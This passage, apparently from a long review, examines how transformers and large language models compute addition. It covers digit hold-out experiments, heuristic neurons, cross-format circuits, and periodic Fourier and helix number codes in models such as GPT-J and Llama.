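Lee and colleagues had that control over their equation-only network. The accuracy of about 85% mentioned earlier was for answers in the usual order. When the network wrote the units digit first, the outcome was different. Somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 training examples, it went from being unable to add to getting nearly every new sum right. Four thousand examples cover 0.4% of the million possible pairs. (Networks trained on addition with remainders can make a similar jump long after they have memorised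 their training examples, which a later section takes up.)

Lee and colleagues offer an explanation for the suddenness from a branch of mathematics called matrix completion, which deals with filling in the missing cells of a table. Write *M*(*a*, *b*) for the cell that contains *a* + *b*. Then for any four numbers

*M*(*a*, *b*) = *M*(*a*, *d*) + *M*(*c*, *b*) − *M*(*c*, *d*)

If 36+59 is missing but the table contains 36+20=56, 70+59=129 and 70+20=90, the missing cell must be 56+129−90=95. Each cell filled this way can help fill others. When few cells are known, most rows and columns are not linked and the process stops early, but above a certain density of known cells it fills the whole table.

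The addition table has rank 2, which means that two columns of numbers and two rows are enough to generate all of it. For a table with *n* rows and *n* columns, the number of known cells needed to fill in the rest grows roughly in proportion to *n*, while the total number of cells grows as *n*². Lee and colleagues gave the same random samples of two-digit sums to their network and to a standard algorithm for completing tables. Both became almost perfect at around 1,500 samples from a table of 10,000 cells.

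The network can't have been doing matrix completion, despite the close resemblance. Matrix completion treats 36 as a label for a row and has no access to its digits. If no sum in the training data includes 36, the row is empty and matrix completion can't fill it. The earlier test showed that the network could answer sums with numbers missing from the training data, so it was using the digits. The two may share a threshold only because any learning method needs examples from a certain share of the table.

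In a harder test, Lee and colleagues trained separate networks on data that had no 5s in one place (units, tens or hundreds) but kept them in the others. The table gives each network's accuracy on sums with a 5 in the place where its training data had none.

| Place of the 5 | Usual order, 5s in training | Usual order, 5s removed | Units first, 5s in training | Units first, 5s removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
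| Units | 87.5% | 76.7% | 99.9% | 66.0% |
| Tens | 88.7% | 78.5% | 99.95% | 94.2% |
| Hundreds | 91.8% | 83.5% | 100% | 85.5% |

A network that used the same rule in every column would have lost no accuracy, because it could have learned to add 5 from the other columns. With completely separate rules for each column, it would have had little to learn from. The actual networks fell between these two cases. Accuracy dropped most in the units column, where the units-first network did worse than the one that wrote its answers in the usual order. Lee and colleagues suggest that the units column is the best place to learn single-digit addition because it never receives a carry, and that failing there then causes errors in the other columns.

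They conclude that the network learned something beyond memorisation but short of a flexible algorithm, "a mapping function constrained to trained digit lengths". They contrast this with the finding by Razeghi and colleagues that GPT-J did worse on less common numbers, since the small network could add numbers it had never seen. Tokenisation may explain the difference. The small network read each number digit by digit, so a new number consisted of familiar parts, whereas a model that reads 36 as one token has to learn about it separately from 37.

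*Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains theoretically when a network should succeed on new sums. Each column contains two digits and a possible incoming carry, so it has at most 200 cases. If training on, say, four-digit sums covers every case in every column, a network trained for long enough should get all other four-digit sums right, and shorter ones too. Whether it gets longer sums right depends on how it encodes position. The paper also describes a case where training falls short, in which both numbers in every training sum have four digits and start with a digit above 5. The network is then never trained on a small or empty leading column, and it fails on shorter sums.

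On this account, a sum counts as unseen only if it contains a case missing from training, and a new pair of numbers may contain no such case. However, the argument assumes unlimited training, and it concerns what a network can approximate, without identifying the mechanism it uses. Lee and colleagues' usual-order network shows that real training can achieve much less than the theory allows.

### Holding sums out of general text

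Researchers can get similar control over a model trained on ordinary text by first removing arithmetic from the text. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, did this with a large collection of web pages, deleting any text with symbols such as "+" or "=" and turning most numerals into words. They kept 45.1% of the documents. They trained a GPT-2-sized model on the remaining documents, then taught it sums and differences of two to four single digits, using 10,000 examples that never added or subtracted zero. Zero still appeared as the last digit of answers such as 10.

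The model failed on test problems with zero when that digit was held out of training, and so did the versions that had no training on ordinary text. When the researchers held out other digits, the models could solve the problems. A network could interpolate a held-out 5 from the digits on either side. Zero is at the end of the range, but so is 9. Zero is also the only digit that changes nothing when added. However, Zeng and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text needed about half as many examples of zero to reach the same accuracy as those without it, even though the text contained no equations.

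Researchers can also leave the general text as it is and insert problems whose answers they control. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports on a version of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, trained with 0.09% of its data replaced by synthetic mathematics problems. The researchers made sure that no worked solution to a test problem appeared among the training problems. The model solved almost all of the easy test problems and about 40% of those that took five or six steps. It also solved some problems longer than any in its training.

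This experiment is better controlled than any search of the training text, because the researchers decided in advance what the inserted problems would leave out. But the problems used arithmetic modulo 23, in which every number is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. That leaves only 529 possible pairs to add, all of which could have appeared in training. The test problems were new in their sequence of steps. Repeating the experiment with ordinary four-digit sums, and removing some of them from the whole corpus in every layout, would show how a model trained on general text handles a short sum that it was not trained on. Nobody seems to have published that experiment.

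## What do the neurons that produce the answer respond to?

Counting sums in the training text can rule out a stored table, but it can't identify what a model uses instead. The graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows a mechanism for a single sum, using features that stand in for the model's neurons. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier studied the neurons themselves in four openly available models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They tested all four arithmetic operations on numbers from 0 to 300, and concluded that most of the neurons that matter for the answer act as heuristics, which together produce it. Their running example is the prompt "226-68=", for which the correct answer is 158.

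### Which layers compute the answer

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) patched whole layers of GPT-J while it answered questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" Patching had a large effect on the answer in three places: the first MLP layer at the two numbers, and the middle attention layers and the MLP layers around layer 20 at the last token.

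To test whether a layer carries the two numbers or their result, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the patching with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. Copying a layer that holds only the result should then change nothing. The late MLP layers' share of the total MLP effect fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, while the effect of the attention layers hardly changed. Attention therefore seems to bring the numbers to the last token, where the late MLP layers turn them into a result. Three other models gave similar figures. When GPT-J had only to find a number in the prompt, the late MLP layers' share was just 8.7%, so they do more in arithmetic than output a number.

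Nikankin and colleagues used barer prompts. In Llama3-8B, "226-68=" is four tokens, and they gave no solved examples, so that parts of the network that read examples wouldn't appear in the results. For each operation, they used 100 prompts to find the relevant parts and 100 to test them, all of which the model answered correctly. They patched one part at a time, using its activity on an unrelated prompt such as "21+17=", and measured

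effect = ½ × [ (*P*\*(38) − *P*(38)) / *P*(38) + (*P*(158) − *P*\*(158)) / *P*\*(158) ]

where *P* is a probability before the replacement and *P*\* is the probability after it. The effect is large if the replacement makes 38, the answer to the other prompt, more likely, or makes 158 less likely. Because these are relative changes, an answer that starts out very improbable can dominate the average. But when the researchers used logits instead, the same parts came out as most important.

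The parts with large effects form a circuit, a subset of the network that performs most of the computation for a task. In Llama3-8B, the circuit contains all the MLP layers but few attention heads, the units of an attention layer that each move information separately. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads are used in every operation, and each copies information to the "=" sign from a different place: the first number, the operator or the second number. Before the heads copy this information, the first MLP layer adds details about each number. One of its neurons is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8.

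To test the circuit, the researchers set everything outside it to its average activity over all the arithmetic prompts. They then divided the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token. If *N* is this ratio,

faithfulness = (*N*(circuit) − *N*(nothing)) / (*N*(whole model) − *N*(nothing))

where *N*(nothing) is the ratio with every part set to its average. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. This is different from an accuracy of 96%, because the correct answer can have nearly the highest logit and still lose to a neighbouring number.

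The researchers also trained probes at each layer and token to identify the answer from 1,000 possibilities. In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, the probes did well only at the "=" sign and only from layer 16 onwards. This suggests that the MLP layers in the second half of the network write the answer.

### Two hundred neurons in each layer

Patching the neurons in these layers one by one showed that very few had a large effect. When Nikankin and colleagues kept only the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and set the others to their averages, faithfulness stayed high. Each operation therefore uses 3,200 neurons over 16 layers, and the sets for different operations overlap only partly.

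To find out what a neuron responds to, they plotted its activity on the same kind of grid as in the Haiku study. They then applied the model's final step directly to the vector the neuron adds, to see which numbers that vector makes more likely. This shortcut, known as the logit lens, leaves out anything that later layers do with the vector.

One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226−68, it slightly raises the logit of 158, but also those of 157 and 159. Other neurons have to distinguish 158 from these neighbors, for instance by responding to even results. The answer comes from the sum of many such contributions, as in the earlier example of 36+59.

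Nikankin and colleagues sorted the patterns they saw into five types.

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers, or the result, lies in an interval | Results from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | One of the numbers, or the result, leaves a certain remainder | Results divisible by 8; the neuron favours 192, 384 and 288 |
| Digit pattern | One of the numbers, or the result, has certain digits in certain places | Results ending in 64; the neuron favours 164 and 464 |
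| Equal operands | The two numbers are the same | In subtraction, the neuron favours 0 |
| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated values (division only) | Results of 4, 5 or 7 |

The heuristics can be direct or indirect. A direct heuristic depends on both numbers, and its neuron raises the logits of suitable results. An indirect heuristic depends on only one number, so it can't identify a result, and its neuron often provides information for later layers instead. For example, one neuron in layer 16 is active when the first number in an addition is small, but the numbers whose logits it raises most (922, 169 and 322) have no obvious connection to the sum.

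Indirect heuristics give the "bag" of heuristics some order, like the graph of heuristics in Haiku. A later section covers whether an ordered set of rules should count as an algorithm.

### How a neuron gets its label

The researchers matched neurons to heuristics automatically. Suppose a heuristic applies to *k* of the possible prompts. They took the *k* prompts on which the neuron was most active and calculated

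score = (number of these prompts to which the heuristic applies) / *k*

The researchers gave a neuron a label if the score reached 0.6, and a neuron could receive several labels. For direct heuristics, before scoring, they multiplied the neuron's activity on each prompt by the logit its vector gives to the correct answer. They labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation and saw no clear pattern in the rest.

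A score of 0.6 is stronger evidence for some heuristics than for others. Of the 45,451 subtractions of numbers from 0 to 300 with a result of zero or more, 4,216 (about 9%) have a result between 150 and 180. A neuron with random activity would score about 0.09 on that heuristic, so a score of 0.6 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the first number is even in about half of the subtractions, so the same neuron would score about 0.5 on "the first number is even", and a slight tendency to respond to even numbers there would be enough to reach 0.6.

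The researchers chose the threshold by inspecting examples and balancing wrong labels against missed ones. They don't give separate figures for neurons that matched only a broad heuristic, so the 91% may include some weak matches. The list of candidate heuristics was also long: for remainders alone, it had 83 versions for each number and another 83 for the result.

### What happens without the labelled neurons

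A neuron's label describes when it is active, but the model might not depend on that activity. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments, setting the activity of selected neurons to zero.

In one experiment, the researchers removed all the neurons labeled with a given heuristic, such as responding to an even first number. They compared 100 prompts that fit the heuristic, such as 226−68, with 100 that don't. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by 29 points on average, from 95% to about 66%. It usually fell less on the others. The researchers give two reasons why the model still got most of the fitting prompts right. Some neurons aren't active on every prompt that fits their heuristic, so removing them has no effect on the prompts where they're inactive. Each prompt also depends on several heuristics, so the others can often make up for the loss of one.

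In the other experiment, they started from a single prompt and listed the heuristics that apply to it. They then removed the neurons with the highest scores for those heuristics, a few in each layer. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons whose heuristics don't apply. Removing the matching neurons reduced accuracy far more in both Llama models and the two older ones. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

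Part of this contrast follows from how the researchers assigned the labels. A neuron whose heuristic doesn't apply to a prompt tends to be inactive on it, and silencing an inactive neuron has no effect. A high score for a direct heuristic also means that the neuron raises the logit of the correct answer on prompts that fit. The small number of neurons it took is more informative. The labels come from a neuron's overall pattern across tens of thousands of prompts, yet they predict which small group the model needs for a particular prompt.

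Neither experiment tests whether the rules act independently and in no particular order. Removing 25 important neurons from every layer would also disrupt a procedure that ran in stages through those neurons.

### Why some answers are wrong

The four models differ greatly in how well they calculate. The table gives their accuracy on prompts with numbers from 0 to 300 and no solved examples.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
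|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division figures overstate the ability of the two weaker models, because the researchers discarded remainders and half of the problems have the answer 0. The addition figure for GPT-J probably understates its ability. Razeghi and colleagues got 88.2% from the same model with two solved examples in the prompt, though on smaller numbers.

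Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for Llama3-8B's mistakes. The model might have too few heuristics for some prompts, or it might have the right ones but they might raise the logit of the correct answer too little. They compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. But together, those neurons raised the logit of the correct answer slightly less than the matching neurons did on the prompts it got right.

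This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A model makes a mistake when another number gets a higher logit than the correct one, so support for the wrong answer matters as much as support for the right one. In the earlier example, a size rule centred slightly too low gave 85 a higher score than 95, although 95 still had strong support. The comparison of totals includes only support for the correct answer. A small difference between two groups of 50 also can't show which kinds of problem fail, or whether they involve carries.

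The circuit is less useful for explaining errors, because the researchers found it using only prompts that the model answered correctly. If some neurons mainly push the model towards wrong answers, this method could have missed them. For Pythia and GPT-J, the findings about addition also describe only a minority of the sums attempted, because these models got most of them wrong.

### How the heuristics develop during training

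To test whether a model learns heuristics late in training, after first relying on some other method, Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia that its developers had published from many points in its training. They started at step 23,000, the earliest copy that did well at arithmetic, and examined one copy every 10,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000.

Of the labelled neurons in the final model, the share that already had the same label rose gradually during training. Other heuristic neurons existed earlier in training and later lost their importance. But the neurons that lasted to the end accounted, on average, for 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed at each stage.

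Nikankin and colleagues repeated the ablation on every copy of Pythia, using 50 correctly answered prompts for each operation. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in all of them. On the project's web page, they conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely. If Pythia had such a mechanism in other neurons, it should still have answered at least some prompts correctly.

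The evidence against a separate backup method is good, at least from step 23,000 onwards. It is weaker on how Pythia first learned to calculate, since the model could already do so at the earliest checkpoint tested. The finding also may not apply to models that add well, because Pythia's final accuracy on addition was 30%. A better model might have replaced its early heuristics with something better, and there is no comparable training history for Llama 3.

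### Other ways to describe the same neurons

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the five types after looking at the grids, and that the model may divide the task differently. For example, one could describe a neuron that is active for results from 900 to 999 as a range heuristic or as a detector of a 9 in the hundreds place.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that the neurons respond to digits. Using three-digit problems without carries, they looked for groups of neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one place. They then replaced one group's activity with its activity on another problem. For example, copying the units group's activity from 261+512=773 into 347+231=578 should change the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, the answer changed exactly as expected in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.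 These groups are much larger than the circuit of Nikankin and colleagues. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of the groups.

The units group doesn't seem to handle carries. Baeumel and colleagues copied its activity from 347+415=762, where the units digits add up to 12, into 347+231=578. The probability of 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, rose far more than that of 582, which includes the carry.

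They also looked at the strongest neurons in each group and found patterns like those Nikankin and colleagues reported. A neuron in the units group was active for even results, and one in the hundreds group was active for results from 900 to 999. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of these digit circuits, but describe this part of the study as small and preliminary.

The suggestion fits some heuristics better than others. Whether a number is even, or what remainder it leaves after division by 5, depends only on its last digit. But the neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 doesn't depend on just one digit. If it responded only to the tens digit, it would also be active from 250 to 280, which the grid also covered. It must depend on the hundreds digit as well, or on the approximate size of the result.

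Remainders after division by numbers such as 3 or 7 are harder to explain by separate digits, because they depend on every digit of the number. Nikankin and colleagues dropped divisors that matched no neurons and kept 3, 7, 11 and 13, which implies that some neurons matched these.

A third way to describe neurons is by how their activity repeats as the total increases. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) sorts 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B this way. The next section covers these periodic codes. A neuron that responds to every tenth total fits all three descriptions equally well, so labelling a high share of neurons with one description doesn't show that it is better than the other two.

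Tokenisation also limits the findings, because every number and result in the study was a single token. Nikankin and colleagues say a model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time might work differently. Even for Llama 3, the circuit applies only to results below 1,000, since the model splits larger numbers into several tokens.

### Were any of the problems new to the models?

Nikankin and colleagues don't describe checking their prompts against training data. There are only 90,601 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, and a large body of text may contain many of them as sums. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on unseen sums.

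The grids give indirect evidence about whether the heuristics work on unseen sums. The neurons the researchers found are active across bands and regular patterns, whereas a neuron that stored only 226−68=158 would appear as a single bright point. The neuron for results from 150 to 180 covers more than 4,000 subtractions, and it could be active even for one missing from the model's training data.

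The model probably doesn't depend on thousands of neurons that each store one answer. The researchers were unlikely to find such neurons, because they ranked neurons by their average effect over many prompts, and a neuron that stored one answer would have almost no effect on the average. But when they kept only the 200 top neurons in each layer and set the rest to their averages, the correct answers on separate test prompts still had high logits. This should not have happened if the model had depended on the neurons that the ranking missed.

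A direct test would hold certain pairs out of training and then check whether the matching neurons are active for them.

### Do the same neurons work in word problems and code?

Haiku's feature for 6 and 9 was also active in tables and citations, so neurons in other models might work across formats too. Stolfo and colleagues had already compared questions with numerals to questions with number words in GPT-J, using numbers from 1 to 20. In layer 19, half of the 400 most important coordinates of the layer's output were the same for both kinds of question, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Nikankin and colleagues later studied MLP neurons instead, and the difference can matter. In a test of subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred times as many output coordinates as neurons to account for a model's behaviour.

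In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared how individual neurons respond to the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. They tested three Llama models, with about one, three and eight billion weights. Accuracy depended heavily on the format. On 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B got 96.9% right as code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as word problems.

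For each format and operation, the researchers collected 200 problems that the model answered correctly and used half of them to rank neurons. They selected 2,000 candidates per layer with a fast approximation, then ranked these with full activation patching. The overlap between the three formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Lower in the ranking, neurons were increasingly specific to one format.

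Naganna and colleagues then tested the shared neurons. When they set the other neurons in the later layers to their average activations, addition and subtraction came close to full faithfulness with circuits of roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed larger circuits. Removing only the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. They left the attention layers and earlier MLP layers intact, so the results concern only the last part of the computation.

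Naganna and colleagues also took calculations that a model got right as code or as a word problem but wrong as symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same circuit rather than from a different circuit.

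The percentages make these repairs look like stronger evidence for the cause of the failures than they are. By the later layers of the successful run, the shared neurons are already writing the correct answer. Copying their activity into the failed run therefore supplies that answer, whether the failed run had used the wrong neurons, misread one of the numbers, or combined the right numbers badly. The experiment does show that the same neurons can supply the answer in more than one format.

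Finally, Naganna and colleagues applied the labelling method of Nikankin and colleagues, with the same threshold, to the shared neurons. In Llama-3-8B, 53.9% of the labelled addition neurons had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, compared with about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For the other operations, the share was between 20% and 25%. Naganna and colleagues describe the neurons' roles as consistent. This is true of partial matches, since a neuron can have several labels and most of them usually carry over. The low rate of exact agreement may be partly due to the threshold. If a neuron scores 0.61 for a heuristic on symbols and 0.59 on code, it gets the label only on symbols, although its behaviour hardly differs.

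## Do models add by rotating periodic number codes instead?

Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons and concluded that language models add with a bag of heuristics. Some researchers who started instead from the vectors that models use to represent numbers concluded that a model places each number on several circles and adds two numbers by adding their angles. This is like finding the time five hours after nine o'clock on a clock face. The same procedure would work for every pair of numbers, including pairs the model has never seen.

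### Numbers as positions on circles

On a clock with ten hours instead of twelve, the number 36 falls at 6 and 59 falls at 9. Each hour takes up 36°, so their angles are 216° and 324°. These add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5, so the sum ends in 5. This circle has period 10 because every tenth number lands in the same place. When part of a number's code repeats like this, researchers call that part a Fourier feature.

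A network can store a position on a circle as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. Adding two angles then means combining the coordinates as follows:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 36 and 59 on the circle of period 10, the first line gives (−0.809 × 0.809) − (−0.588 × −0.588) = −1, and the second gives 0. The point (−1, 0) is at 180°, as expected.

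Goodfire describes the whole calculation as several small additions that run in parallel, one for each circle. For 36+59 they are:

| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | What this says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It ends in 0 or 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It ends in 95 |

No circle passes a carry to another. Neighbouring numbers on the circle of period 100 are only 3.6° apart, so the model may also need the circles with shorter periods, as Goodfire suggested.

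Suppose each circle adds the cosine of the angle between a candidate answer and the correct sum to that candidate's logit. If the sum is 95 and the circles have equal weights, 95 scores 4, while 94 and 96 score about 1.1. But 85 and 105 score about 3.8, because only the largest circle distinguishes them from 95. If a model worked this way, most of its mistakes would be off by exactly ten. It would also need some other code for size, because 195 scores 4 as well.

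### Long and short waves in GPT-2

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", using numbers up to 260, and kept 10% of the examples for testing. The model got 99.74% of the test examples right.

They then converted each layer's output into logits for the possible answers and broke these down into waves. Long waves (low frequencies) raised the logits of numbers close to the correct total, while short waves (high frequencies), mostly with periods around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raised the logits of numbers with the correct remainder. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's provisional answer was often within 10 of the correct one but seldom exactly right.

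To test whether the model needed these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the layers' outputs. They set the boundary between long and short periods at about 10.4. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Layers filtered | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model missed by 10, 50 or 100 but usually kept the correct last digit. Without short waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. A system with one rule for size and another for the last digit would make the same two kinds of error if it lost one rule or the other. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the model handles size and last digit separately, which both accounts predict, but it doesn't show that the model adds by rotation.

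Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention layers mainly handle the remainders and MLP layers the size. This is hard to reconcile with the patching experiments of Stolfo and colleagues, in which attention brought the numbers to the last token and the late MLP layers computed the result. The table is compatible with both. Removing short waves from the MLP layers alone does little harm, but removing them from both kinds of layer does far more harm than removing them from attention alone. Some attention layers may also be passing on remainders that earlier MLP layers computed.

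### The helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula for the whole code of a number. They write the running state at the token for a number *a* as

*h*(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*₁), sin(2π*a*/*T*₁), …, cos(2π*a*/*T*₄), sin(2π*a*/*T*₄)]

with periods *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100. *C* is a matrix that they fitted to each layer. The first term grows in a straight line with the number, and the other eight are the coordinates of the four circles. A line combined with a circle makes a curve like a spiral staircase, so they call the code a helix.

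GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% right, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right. Each prompt gave a short instruction before the sum.

A formula with nine terms might fit the vectors well and still miss whatever the model uses. So Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix's version of the right one, and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose. At the best layer for each method, the average rises were:

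| What they inserted | Rise in the correct logit |
|---|---|
| The real vector | 8.34 |
| Helix (line and circles) | 7.21 |
| Circles only | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix reproduced most of the real vector's effect, and nearly all of that came from the circles. The helix also outperformed the nine-direction summary on numbers left out of the fitting, while a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix directions from the state damaged GPT-J's addition about as much as removing the entire state at that position. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses a periodic code for the numbers it reads.

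A model may use circles for addition because a straight line isn't precise enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors. It fitted very well, with an *R*² of 0.997, but adding positions on the line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. The line gives a good estimate of a number's size, but an exact answer requires an error of less than half a unit.

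They call the adding procedure the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks trained on addition with remainders. They propose that in GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers' helices to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the total, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits. At some layers, a nine-term helix for the total reproduced the state at the last token better than a summary with 27 directions. Of the 20 most important attention heads, 11 copied the two numbers' helices and five wrote the total's helix to the output. This may be part of what Zhou and colleagues saw in GPT-2-XL.

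The neurons fit this explanation fairly well. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons (4,587) were enough to answer 80% of the prompts with the rest set to their averages. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each of these neurons as a sum of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. When they substituted these descriptions for the real inputs, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. The neurons depended mainly on the two separate numbers before layer 19 and mainly on the total from layer 19 onward.

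### What the helix leaves unexplained

Kantamneni and Tegmark show that GPT-J has codes for the two numbers and, a few layers later, a code for their total. They suggest that the model uses the trigonometric identity to compute the total's code from the other two, but they could not isolate this central step.

The gap matters because an MLP neuron in GPT-J adds its inputs and applies a fixed curve to the result, rather than multiplying them. The straight-line part of the helix is easy to add, since the size of the total is the sum of the two sizes. The circular parts require products such as cos *x* cos *y*, so GPT-J has to build these products out of many neurons. One way is to use neurons that respond to particular combinations, such as a 6 and a 9, which is what a look-up rule does.

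In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix worked well for the numbers in the prompt but fit the total less well, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama likely uses a modified method. In GPT-J, the helix did worse than the nine-direction summary on integer division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on solving *x* − *a* = 0. GPT-J's number vectors also change abruptly at 100, so the formula for two-digit numbers may not carry over to three-digit ones.

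GPT-J's mistakes are roughly what we would expect if it added using circles. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. The sums with answers ten too low were not significantly more likely to require a carry than the other sums it got wrong, which suggests that forgotten carries weren't the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the final conversion from helix to logits.

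### Months, weekdays and hours in Llama

Feucht and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence about how Llama 3.1 8B combines periodic codes. Their paper is the research behind Goodfire's example of six months after August. They found that Llama doesn't get the answer by moving six places around a circle of months, although it represents the months on their own circle and could in principle do so. At the last token, they could already control the answer from layer 18, but the circle for the answer month becomes readable only in layers 22 to 25.

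Layer 18 contains an ordinary total. When researchers copied the relevant part of the state from "six months after August" into a written sum, Llama output 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of transfers gave the expected number or that number plus 100. Totals of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they produced different numbers in the written sum, so Llama had not yet reduced them to a month. When Llama named the wrong month, 63% of the transfers still showed the right total.

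The researchers then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write to the directions controlling this total, and found 28, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on written sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Most of the new errors in the second test were on sums of two large numbers, so the 28 may leave out some neurons that track size.

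The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron in the period-5 group is active at every fifth total and writes to the circle of period 5. Each neuron in the group adds an arrow in its own direction, with a length that depends on its activity, and only the sum of these arrows points to the total's position on the circle. For example, four hours after 18:00 gives a total of 22, so the combined arrows point near 0 on the circle of period 2 and near 2 on the circles of periods 5, 10 and 20.

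The period-2 group has two neurons. One is active when an even number is added to an odd one, and the other when both numbers are even. Switching off both neurons moved probability from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers, as one would expect if the short-period codes refine a rough estimate.

Unlike GPT-J's MLP neurons, each of Llama's takes two readings of the state and multiplies them, so it could compute a product like cos *x* cos *y* directly. On months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends on the starting point and another that depends on the number of steps. On written sums, however, both readings of all 28 neurons depend on both numbers. So Llama has the components to apply the identity, but these results don't yet show that it does so when it adds 36 and 59.

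### When do networks develop periodic codes?

A wave in a model's number vectors is weaker evidence that the model adds by rotation than it may seem. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in old word-vector methods, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. The count can't add, and presumably has the waves because people write round numbers more often.

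Fu and colleagues also trained probes to read remainders from the vectors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For a transformer with 300 million weights, the score was 96 for odd or even and 85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored about 0 after training on the same text, even though its period-10 wave was stronger. The strength of the wave depends on how far apart the average vectors for each last digit are. If individual numbers are scattered widely around those averages, the groups overlap and a linear probe can't separate them. This weakens arguments based only on wave spectra, but not the evidence from the filtering and patching experiments.

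The readable codes came from the context in which numbers appear in text. When Fu and colleagues swapped numbers between texts, the last-digit score fell from 85.4 to 28.8. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often each number appears overall, the score fell to chance, though the waves remained. The model trained on intact text later learned six- and nine-digit addition much faster than the model trained on random numbers.

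Networks can also develop these codes from sums alone, depending on tokenisation. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on sums of up to nine digits, with up to three digits per token. To add 600 and 700 in one group, the network must output 300 and carry 1 to the next group, so each output token is a remainder after division by 1,000. In all these networks, probes could read the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When totals only went up to 999, every number fit in a single token and no sum wrapped around. The codes then varied with the training method and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance.

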